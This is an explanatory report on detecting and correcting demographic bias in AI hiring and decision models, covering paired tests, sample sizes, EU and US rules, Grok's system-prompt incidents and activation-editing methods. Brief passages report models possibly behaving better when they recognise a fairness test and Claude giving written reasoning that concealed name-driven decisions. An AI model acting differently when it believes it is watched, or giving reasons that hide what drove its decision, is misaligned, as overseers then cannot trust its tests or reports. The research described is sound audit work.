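Counterfactual pairs remove such differences. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) used them in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* to test Jev, a model that returns a choice or a score with probabilities instead of text. They asked Jev what opening price to offer a car buyer, and changed only the buyer's name. The buyer was always a 30-year-old bank systems analyst from a wealthy part of Chicago with independent financing. Across 125 names, the average prices for White, Black and Hispanic men and women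 all lay between $29,529 and $29,540. A car dealer's log could easily show gaps of hundreds of dollars between the same groups, because real customers differ in where they live, what they earn and how they pay.

The company can narrow the problem by comparing only applicants who have the certificate. But it can do this only for features in the log, and applicants with the same certificate may still differ in experience or in how well they write. When a southern applicant scores 67, the log doesn't show what she would have scored with a northern name, which would settle the question. It also doesn't show whether the applicants the company turned away would have been good bookkeepers.

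The company can create the missing entry if it has kept the full input, the system prompt and the model version. It can then repeat its paired test on CVs from the log, running each several times if the model gives varying scores to the same text. Supplying realistic test cases may be the log's most valuable use. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the company can test only the new one.

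### How many cases a comparison needs

Chance produces gaps too, and a small gap needs a surprisingly large log. Suppose the true acceptance rates are p₁ and p₂. A standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no gap, the company would wrongly report a gap in about one sample out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the company would detect a real gap of the assumed size in four samples out of five.

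For rates of 50% and 45%, the term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. Dividing by 0.05² gives 199, and multiplying by 2.8² = 7.84 gives about 1,560 cases per group. For rates of 50% and 48%, the same steps give about 9,800. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

The company has 2,000 applicants. If half of them are southerners, the company would detect a five-point gap only about 60% of the time. If only 200 are southerners, the gap would have to be about ten points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

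Counterfactual pairs need far fewer cases. Suppose the model rejects 6% of CVs only when they have a southern name, and 1% only when they have a northern one. The gap is again five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it with the same power. The two CVs in a pair differ only in the name, so differences between applicants add no noise. A larger log would also reduce the noise, but it would not solve the problem of the certificates.

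### Shifts that the answers do not show

An operator who logs only final answers can miss an effect completely. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 41,500 responses from Jev in the week up to 5 October 2026 and compared its answers with the probabilities it returned.

In one task, researchers tested Jev for the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing a project because one has already spent money on it. They asked Jev whether to invest in an unattractive project, sometimes adding that the investor had already paid for part of it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, but mentioning the earlier spending raised the average probability of investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the classic version of the task, and from zero to just over 9% in an adapted version. An operator who logged only the answers would miss this effect because every answer was the same.

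The framing task had larger effects. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, with the outcomes described either as gains or as losses. Jev chose the gamble in only 15 of 2,000 responses. In the classic version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the gamble's probability by an average of 34 percentage points. In the adapted version, it lowered the probability by 11 points. If an operator had measured only the classic version and corrected for the effect by subtracting 34 points, the correction would have increased the error in the adapted version.

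These shifts matter when software acts on the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% sends the customer to a person, even though the model's preferred answer hasn't changed. In the company's case, a drop from 90 to 86 points changes nothing for the applicant, but a drop from 72 to 68 means she doesn't get an interview. If the company logs only invitations, it sees the bias only in applicants near the threshold. Moving the threshold would change which applicants' outcomes the bias affects.

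The operator should store the probability of every option, not just the confidence value that Jev returns with them. The confidence value depends only on the highest probability and the number of options. With three options, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.4, and so do 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a log of confidence values would not show a shift from one set to the other.

The log should also record the order of the options. In one task, Jev chose between a programme that removed one risk completely and one that reduced harm more overall. It chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses when that option came second and 65.6% when it came first.

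A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Another task was to judge whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely. In the adapted version, Jev chose the wrong answer all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a human would have missed these errors.

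The study is a working draft that used one classic and one adapted scenario for most of the biases. Hundreds of repetitions show how Jev responds to those prompts, but it may respond differently to others. The study's warning about logs holds however common the effects are, because one case proves that identical answers can hide a shift. Many chat models don't give operators probabilities for their decisions, but if a model's answers vary, an operator can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

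### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk because they appear in Annex III, its list of sensitive uses. The EU has postponed the duties that follow from this status. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as machinery. The site's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the duties of deployers, the Act's term for operators.

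The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) does the article specify minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A hiring tool could therefore probably comply without recording probabilities or anything that identifies applicants' groups.

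Article 13 also requires the provider to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Recruiters can therefore correct individual decisions, but the article does not oblige anyone to close a gap between groups.

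Article 26 requires deployers to collect information about a system but gives them only a limited role in correcting it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks to the provider and the authorities. They must also suspend use if a risk appears, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). The provider is mainly responsible for repairs. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists "necessary corrective actions" among providers' duties, under Article 20.

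The company may not have all the logs it needs to detect a bias. It has to keep them only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and if it rents access to the model, the developer may hold some of them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If the company receives 2,000 applications in half a year and deletes older entries, it will never have the 3,120 cases needed to detect a five-point gap reliably.

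None of these four articles states how large a gap may be or requires the deployer to run a paired test. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to obtain a bias audit of such tools.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US rules cover what federal agencies buy, and "bias" in them mostly means political bias. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, then told agencies how to apply them.

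Under his memorandum, agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a document summarizing the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints about outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts and for the results and methods of bias tests, including tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, but it should avoid asking for sensitive technical data such as weights. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Contracts should allow an agency to terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

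Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A developer could therefore comply with this part of the principle by disclosing a judgment and leaving it in place. The principle fits the company's problem poorly, because nobody intended the four-point gap and it isn't obviously ideological.

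Agencies have continued to implement the memorandum, which lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. Harper (2026) reported similar guidance from the Defense Department in October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The guidance includes templates for choosing what a vendor must disclose and for writing the principles into contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

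The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has loosened its draft requirements for language models. The draft clause of June 2026 would have obliged contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and neutral. The final clause, in force since 19 October, requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that the change reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was, technically and contractually. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if an agency asks.

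The final clause requires more disclosure than correction, but it gives agencies some useful powers. The government may run its own automated bias tests and suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor must report any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs within seven days. An operator in the company's position would benefit from the same notice, since an update can undo a correction.

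The clause also requires practical ways for people to oversee the system, intervene in it and trace what it did. If a model reasons or searches before it answers, agencies must be able to see a summary of the steps the system recorded. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this requirement does not include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The clause gives agencies ownership of their data, but this may not cover the logs, because the clause excludes them from its definition of the model's output data.

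### Grok's published system prompts

Under the American rules, an agency may ask to see system prompts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further and published the system prompts of its chatbot Grok after an incident on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt, as it had for another incident that February. According to Neowin (2025), xAI did not disclose who had made the change.

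Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so the public could comment on every change. The company also promised checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, since whoever made this change had bypassed the existing review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

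Publishing Grok's prompt helps people outside xAI find a suspicious instruction and see when it appeared. But it can't stop an employee from adding one, which is what the review is for. It also works only if the published prompt matches the one Grok is running, and an employee who gets around the review could presumably change the live prompt without updating the public copy.

Even an accurate copy of the prompts may not explain a particular answer. That same month, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The prompts were on GitHub by the time The Decoder described the episode, but xAI had not said whether the unauthorised change was responsible. A reader could search the prompts for an instruction about the subject, but someone would have had to run Grok with and without a given line to find out whether it had caused the answer.

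In July 2025, about two months after xAI had promised to publish Grok's prompts, Grok posted racist and antisemitic messages. The Decoder reported that xAI then reversed changes to the prompt. Publishing the prompts had not prevented another serious failure, though a single case can't show whether it made such failures rarer or shorter. xAI could reverse the changes because it ran the chatbot and wrote its instructions, but an outsider who had noticed a worrying line on GitHub beforehand could only have complained to xAI or stopped using Grok.

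## Correcting a known hiring bias by instruction and by internal edits

The company that screens bookkeepers knows from its paired test that a southern name lowers an applicant's score by four points. The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to ignore names. If the company ran the model on its own machines, it could also edit the activations that represent where an applicant comes from. Researchers have tried both methods on racial and gender bias in hiring.

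### An instruction that worked in simple cases

Early results favoured correcting bias by instruction. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to make a job offer, approve a loan or grant a visa. Each question described a person in about a paragraph, and "yes" was always the good outcome for that person. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 versions, and recorded the probability Claude gave to "yes".

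They summarised the differences in a discrimination score, which is the change in log(p/(1 − p)) compared with a 60-year-old white man, where p is the probability of a yes. A score of zero means no difference. If the white man's chance of a yes is 50%, a score of 1.0 means the other person's chance is 73%. Before any correction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

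The researchers then added statements to the end of the questions. In one of the most effective, they told Claude that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk and that using them was illegal, and asked it to decide as if those details had been removed. The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15. That is still a difference of nearly four percentage points for somebody whose chance would otherwise be 50%, but little more than one point for somebody at 90%.

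Tamkin and colleagues noted that a model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, so they compared Claude's decisions before and after the instruction. The correlation was about 92%, so Claude was still distinguishing between cases in much the same way. But a correlation doesn't change when every probability falls by the same amount, so this check could miss an instruction that made Claude harsher on everybody.

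Another reason for caution is that rewriting the questions in a different style, such as a more emotional one, changed the discrimination score over a range similar to that of the corrective statements. The questions also contained only short descriptions, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that results might differ for longer documents such as résumés.

### Zero bias by rejecting everyone

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that similar instructions failed on two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. In the hiring task, the model received a job title and an applicant's first name, experience, degree and number of referrals, and answered yes or no. In a similar task, it decided on university applicants. The names suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

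The bias score measures how much a model's answers vary when the same qualifications appear under a name from each of the four groups. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the score is the standard deviation of the four answers, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four answers agree, 43.3 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split two against two.

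On hiring, Gemma started with a score of 8.55, which means the applicant's name changed the answer for between 17% and 20% of profiles. The researchers then added the instruction "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion." The score rose to 20.34, which means the name changed the answer for more than 40% of profiles. The share of applicants hired fell from 64% to 44%.

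Another instruction was that the recruiter did not support affirmative action and that the policy should not affect the decision. Given this instruction, Gemma rejected every applicant, so its bias score fell to zero. When told not to discriminate, LLaMA accepted 99% of applicants, which lowered its hiring score from 26.79 to 1.79.

These numbers are no evidence of fairness, because a very low or very high acceptance rate limits how large the gap between groups can be. If two groups of equal size have an average acceptance rate a, the largest possible gap is 2a when a is below one half, since the lower group's rate can't fall below zero, and 2(1 − a) when a is above one half. With an average of 1% or 99%, the gap can't exceed two percentage points, however strongly the model favours one group among the few cases it treats differently. The company should therefore report the share of applicants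 who pass alongside the gap.

A model can have a normal pass rate without choosing good bookkeepers, so the company needs a second paired test that changes something that should affect its decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) removed required qualifications from applications for 14 jobs. Removing one didn't make Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlist applicants less often for any job, and removing three did so for only two. Its numerical scores fell for 11 jobs after one removal and for all 14 after three. A yes-or-no answer can stay the same because an applicant is far from the threshold, but a screener that rarely reacts to missing qualifications could look fair in a test that changes only names and still be useless.

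### Editing the part of the activations that carries race

Nguyen and Tan also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. They looked for a subspace, a set of directions taken together, in the models' activations. Gemma's activations at each layer are lists of 2,048 numbers, and the race subspace that worked best had 500 dimensions.

To find it, they used a method called distributed alignment search. Take an application from Scott, who has excellent grades, and one from Deandre, who has poor ones. The researchers kept Scott's activations outside a candidate subspace and replaced the part inside it with Deandre's:

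new activations = Scott's part outside the subspace + Deandre's part inside it

If the subspace encodes race and little else, the model should now decide as if it had read Scott's grades under Deandre's name. The researchers could check this by giving the model that application and comparing the two decisions. They adjusted the subspace over about two thousand such pairs to make the decisions agree as often as possible. On new pairs, the decisions agreed up to 85% of the time for Gemma in admissions and up to 84% in hiring. For LLaMA, the highest rate was a little over 70%.

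The researchers then made two kinds of edit. One replaced the part of the activations inside the subspace with its average over many applicants, so that every applicant had the same value there. The other deleted that part. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size, and replaced all of a layer's activations with their average. The table shows Gemma's results alongside those of the two instructions.

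| Change to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 8.55 | 64% |
| "Do not discriminate" | 19.60 | 30% | 20.34 | 44% |
| No support for affirmative action | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.75 | 60% | 5.31 | 67% |
| Race subspace deleted | 2.60 | 63% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Random subspace deleted | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |
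| Whole layer averaged | 11.94 | 55% | 29.30 | 41% |

Averaging the race subspace reduced the bias score by 57% in admissions and just under 38% in hiring, and acceptance rates stayed reasonable. In hiring, the four groups' acceptance rates ended within 1.5 points of each other. But a bias score of 5.31 means that the name still changed the answer for more than a tenth of profiles. Those changes now went in different directions and cancelled out in the group rates, but the model still rejected some applicants because of their names.

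The edit worked less well in new settings. The researchers took the subspace from admissions profiles written as paragraphs and used it on profiles written as bulleted lists. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but the acceptance rate also fell, from 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace reduced the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole layer did almost as well.

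The best transfer was from admissions to hiring, where averaging reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67. But deleting a random subspace at the same layer also reduced it, to 3.95, and raised the acceptance rate about as much as averaging did. So much of that improvement may have had nothing to do with race. Nguyen and Tan did not try averaging a random subspace, which would have been the fairest comparison for their best edit.

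On LLaMA's hiring decisions, the edit made things worse even without a change of setting. The bias score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. LLaMA had hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of White ones, and after the edit it hired 20% and 85%. The researchers had located something that affected the decisions but could not set it to a fair level. (The difference between detecting a tendency inside a model and being able to steer it is a general problem, and hiring is only one example.)

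These were small models, and the researchers had searched for prompts that made them biased so that there would be something to correct. The results therefore don't show how common such biases are, but they do show that an operator needs to test an edit in the format the model will receive in use.

### Realistic details brought the gap back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated the comparison with larger models and real résumés from IT workers. They used four anti-bias instructions, including one from the study of Claude 2.0, that ranged from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

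In a simple test, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates were about two points or less. The researchers then added text that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew to more than 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the tests, gaps averaged over the four instructions reached 12 points, and gaps with individual instructions came close to 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

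The gaps remained about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking for a short chain of thought before the answer seemed to help at first, because the three commercial models then showed little racial bias with Meta's details. The gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (They used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet here, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody.)

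The acceptance rates may partly explain this. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test but only 40% when given Meta's details. A name can change the outcome only for candidates near the threshold, as with the company's cut-off of 70, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has few such candidates. This would also fit the results with reasoning, where the models accepted most candidates until the researchers asked them to be selective.

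Strictness doesn't explain everything. If it did, the instructions would never have removed the preference, and the simple test would just have failed to detect it. But with one instruction and Meta's details, Claude 4 Sonnet still accepted about 82% of candidates, as many as in some of the simple tests, and had a gap of 7.5 points.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in it, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review it. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

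One of these résumés described a technician with a long career in military and government IT. When the name was Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the experience would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. When it was Todd Baker, Claude gave the same kind of experience as a reason for rejection. (How recruiters respond when they know that a model's advice is biased is a separate question.)

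### Affine concept editing, step by step

Karvonen and Marks then tried an internal edit called affine concept editing on the four open-weight models in their study. It moves the model's internal representation of every candidate to the same point along the line that separates two groups. The procedure is the same for race and gender and runs separately at each layer.

The researchers first computed the average activations for each group, such as r₊ for texts about White people and r₋ for texts about Black people. They took these texts from Tamkin and colleagues' simple decision questions rather than from the résumés, so the edit had to work on a different kind of text from the one used to derive it.

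Next they found the direction in which the groups differ. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by σ, its standard deviation:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. This step, which the paper calls whitening, gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot anyway. Suppose the groups differ by 6 on one number whose standard deviation is 12, and by 2 on another whose standard deviation is 1. After the division, the differences are about 0.5 and 2, so the second number counts for more. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length 1.

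The position of any activations v along this direction is v·u, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The researchers calculated this position for both group averages and took the midpoint:

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

If the averages lie at 4 and −2, then b = ½ (4 − 2) = 1.

Finally, while the model reads an application, the edit moves its activations to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

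An applicant at 3.5 is 2.5 above the midpoint of 1, so the edit shifts her by −2.5 along u, to 1. An applicant at −1.5 is 2.5 below the midpoint, so the edit shifts her by +2.5, also to 1. The edit doesn't change the parts of the activations at right angles to u, so it can leave information about qualifications intact. The edit makes this shift for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

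A simpler edit would delete the component along u, which sets every applicant's value to 0. In this example, 0 is two units from one group's average and four from the other's, so the model would treat every applicant as somewhat more typical of the first group. Activations at 0 may also be unlike anything the model normally processes. In early trials, deletion damaged the two Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint instead.

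### What the edit corrected and what it cost

With Meta's details and the same four instructions, the edit nearly eliminated the average racial gap in all four models. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap before (points) | Racial gap after (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
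| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |

Across all settings, the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. When résumés had no names but mentioned a college alumni group, the unedited models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the direction it used came from texts with names or stated races. It transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's edits, although the two studies used different models and editing methods.

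The figures of 1% and 2.5% are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's gender gaps with Meta's details were 0.5 points in favour of women, zero, 5.4 in favour of women, and 3.2 in favour of men, which average to 0.7 points in favour of women. But an operator uses only one system prompt, so the 5.4-point gap might matter more than the average. With only 111 résumés, chance could account for some of that gap, and the operator would need a larger test to find out.

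The edit changed who got an interview in ways that the gap doesn't show. In the simple test, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but raising the acceptance rate for White candidates to that for Black candidates would have increased the average by only about five points. The model accepted more candidates from both groups. Mistral's gap closed because its acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from about 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%.

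Neither outcome is necessarily wrong, since equal treatment doesn't determine how many people deserve an interview. But a company with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust its threshold after the edit and measure the gap again, because a new threshold changes which candidates are borderline.

Karvonen and Marks did not compare their edit with the same kind of edit along a random direction. The comparison is worth making because a random subspace reduced Gemma 2B's hiring bias, although a random direction would be unlikely to close the gaps in all four models while leaving their general ability almost intact.

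### Biases in opposite directions

Gemma 2B favoured White applicants over Black ones, but the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black applicants. One possible reason is that newer models have different biases. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of applications. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones. The models from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. The results for gender were similar, in that the early preference was for men and later preferences were mostly for women.

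The date can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2B also dates from 2024. It was much smaller than the models Karvonen and Marks used, and it was given a few facts about each applicant instead of a full résumé. LLaMA 3.2, the other small model, hired Black applicants more often than White ones but favored Asian and Latino applicants over both.

A fixed score adjustment depends on the direction of the bias. If the company adds four points to every southern name and the next version of the model favours southerners, the adjustment will widen the gap. Affine concept editing avoids this problem because it moves both groups to the midpoint, whichever one the model prefers. However, it needs new activation directions for each new model, since activations don't correspond between models.

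Correcting one bias can also leave others in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often. There is no reason to expect an edit for race and gender to help disabled candidates, and it might harm them. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which compares internal edits with instructions, warns that reducing a targeted bias can worsen others. Karvonen and Marks measured only gender bias and racial bias, the latter between two groups.

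### Later tests of both levers

Later studies have mostly confirmed that instructions are unreliable. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Japanese-style résumés. On a scale from 1 to 10, identical résumés scored an average of 0.16 points higher with a woman's name. When the researchers told the models in Japanese to ignore the name and gender completely, the difference was still 0.14, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B showed a significant bias only with the instruction.

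Only one wording of the instruction was tried, and another might do better. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), several published prompting methods for correcting bias had no significant effect on how closely a model's biases carried over into its prompted answers, though two weakened the link on Llama 3 8B. The study also included a control that most tests of instructions lack, in which irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" replaced the corrective text, to check that any improvement came from the instruction's content rather than from the extra text.

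Some of the leading models of 2026 may have less bias to correct. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical decisions. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant gap after they adjusted for the number of tests. The models shortlisted 56% of job candidates, so the result isn't due to them accepting or rejecting nearly everyone.

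Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models usually described a fairness or bias test. The researchers therefore disguised other comparisons by varying the candidates' quality. The models rarely mentioned a test in these comparisons and still showed no detectable racial penalty in hiring. But the prompts were minimal, with no company description and no demand for selectivity. Karvonen and Marks found that adding those details brought the gaps back, so an operator can't assume that the newer models would show no gaps with more detailed prompts.

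There is less evidence for the internal edit. No independent group appears to have published a replication of Karvonen and Marks's result, or a test of the same edit on a leading model from 2026. The closest study is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which used 20 of Karvonen and Marks's résumés to find a direction for expertise in hiring. Steering along that direction reliably changed how often models hired people. This supports the idea that edits can control hiring decisions, but raising or lowering everyone's chances is easier than closing a gap between groups.

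### What the company can use

The company in the example rents access to its model, so it can write an instruction but can't edit the model's internals. For the same reason, Karvonen and Marks could test only instructions on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. To use affine concept editing, the company would have to switch to a model with public weights and run it on machines it controls, or persuade the developer to offer the edit as a service. It might then remove a small bias but end up with a weaker model.

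The company could also remove the names, which requires no access to activations. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced every name with a placeholder, nearly the whole difference between men and women disappeared. This was inevitable, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. A neutral label such as "Applicant 17" might avoid these refusals, but the company would have to check.

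Real applications contain other clues. According to *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models can infer ethnicity from anonymised CVs, mainly through the languages listed, and gender through activities, volunteering and hobbies. A bookkeeper from the south may mention a southern college or sports club, and the company can't remove all such details without also removing qualifications. It can keep names and home towns in a separate file, let the model score the anonymised CVs, and then test the model on new pairs of CVs that differ only in the college or club.

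## Why detecting a tendency inside a model may not give a way to change it

The company could switch to a model with public weights and look for the bias in its activations. It might train a probe to recognise applicants from the south, then push the activations in the opposite direction to the one the probe uses. This plan assumes that a direction that reveals a tendency can also be used to change it. The assumption held for affine concept editing, which used the difference between two groups' activations to close a gap in decisions, but it fails for some other behaviours.

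### How a direction can detect without causing anything

Suppose a model's activations consisted of just two numbers. The first is 5 when a question is about an invented place and −5 when the place is real. The model declines to answer only when the second number is above 3, and the second number stays near 0 for both kinds of question. A probe that reads the first number always correctly identifies whether the place is invented. But adding 10 to that number, or setting it to zero, doesn't change the model's answers, because the decision to decline doesn't depend on it.

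Here the engineer can change the number as much as she likes without changing the behaviour, whereas in the controllability problem described earlier she could read x₂ but had no input that changed it.

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may be only the wording of the questions. It scores equally well whether or not the model's later layers use that difference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same examples, and choosing one only by how well it separates them does not favour directions that affect the behaviour.

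### Code fences and invented places

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B, a small model with 2,304 numbers in its activations at each layer. One was a formatting habit. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks that set off computer code in a chat window.

The researchers took a direction from the model's output weights. These contain a list of numbers for every token, and adding a token's list to the activations makes the model more likely to write that token. They subtracted the list for the code fence from the list for the opening brace, with which plain JSON begins. A position along the resulting direction showed whether an answer would have fences. Adding the direction in layers 20 to 25 also removed the fences from every answer in a test with simple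 sums, and the answers remained correct. None of 100 random directions of the same size had any effect on the fences. One direction therefore both detected the behaviour and controlled it. (Telling the model to leave out the fences also worked every time, so an operator would not have needed the internal edit.)

The other behaviour was making up facts. When asked about something that doesn't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, Gemma invented an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate 50 such questions from 50 about real things, with an AUC of 1.000. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

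To compare detection with control, the researchers built two more directions from the output weights. The detecting direction favoured words that begin cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", over words that begin confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". It separated the invented cases from the real ones almost perfectly. The refusal direction favoured words such as "No" and "cannot" over words such as "Yes".

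The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. If an engineer pushes the activations 10 units along the detecting direction, the push divides as follows:

movement along the refusal direction: 10 × 0.12 = 1.2

movement at right angles to it: √(10² − 1.2²) ≈ 9.9

A direction for telling invented things from real ones, computed as the average activation for invented things minus the average for real ones, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Pushing the activations 10 units along it moves them 0.6 units away from refusal, and nearly all of the push goes into changes unrelated to refusal.

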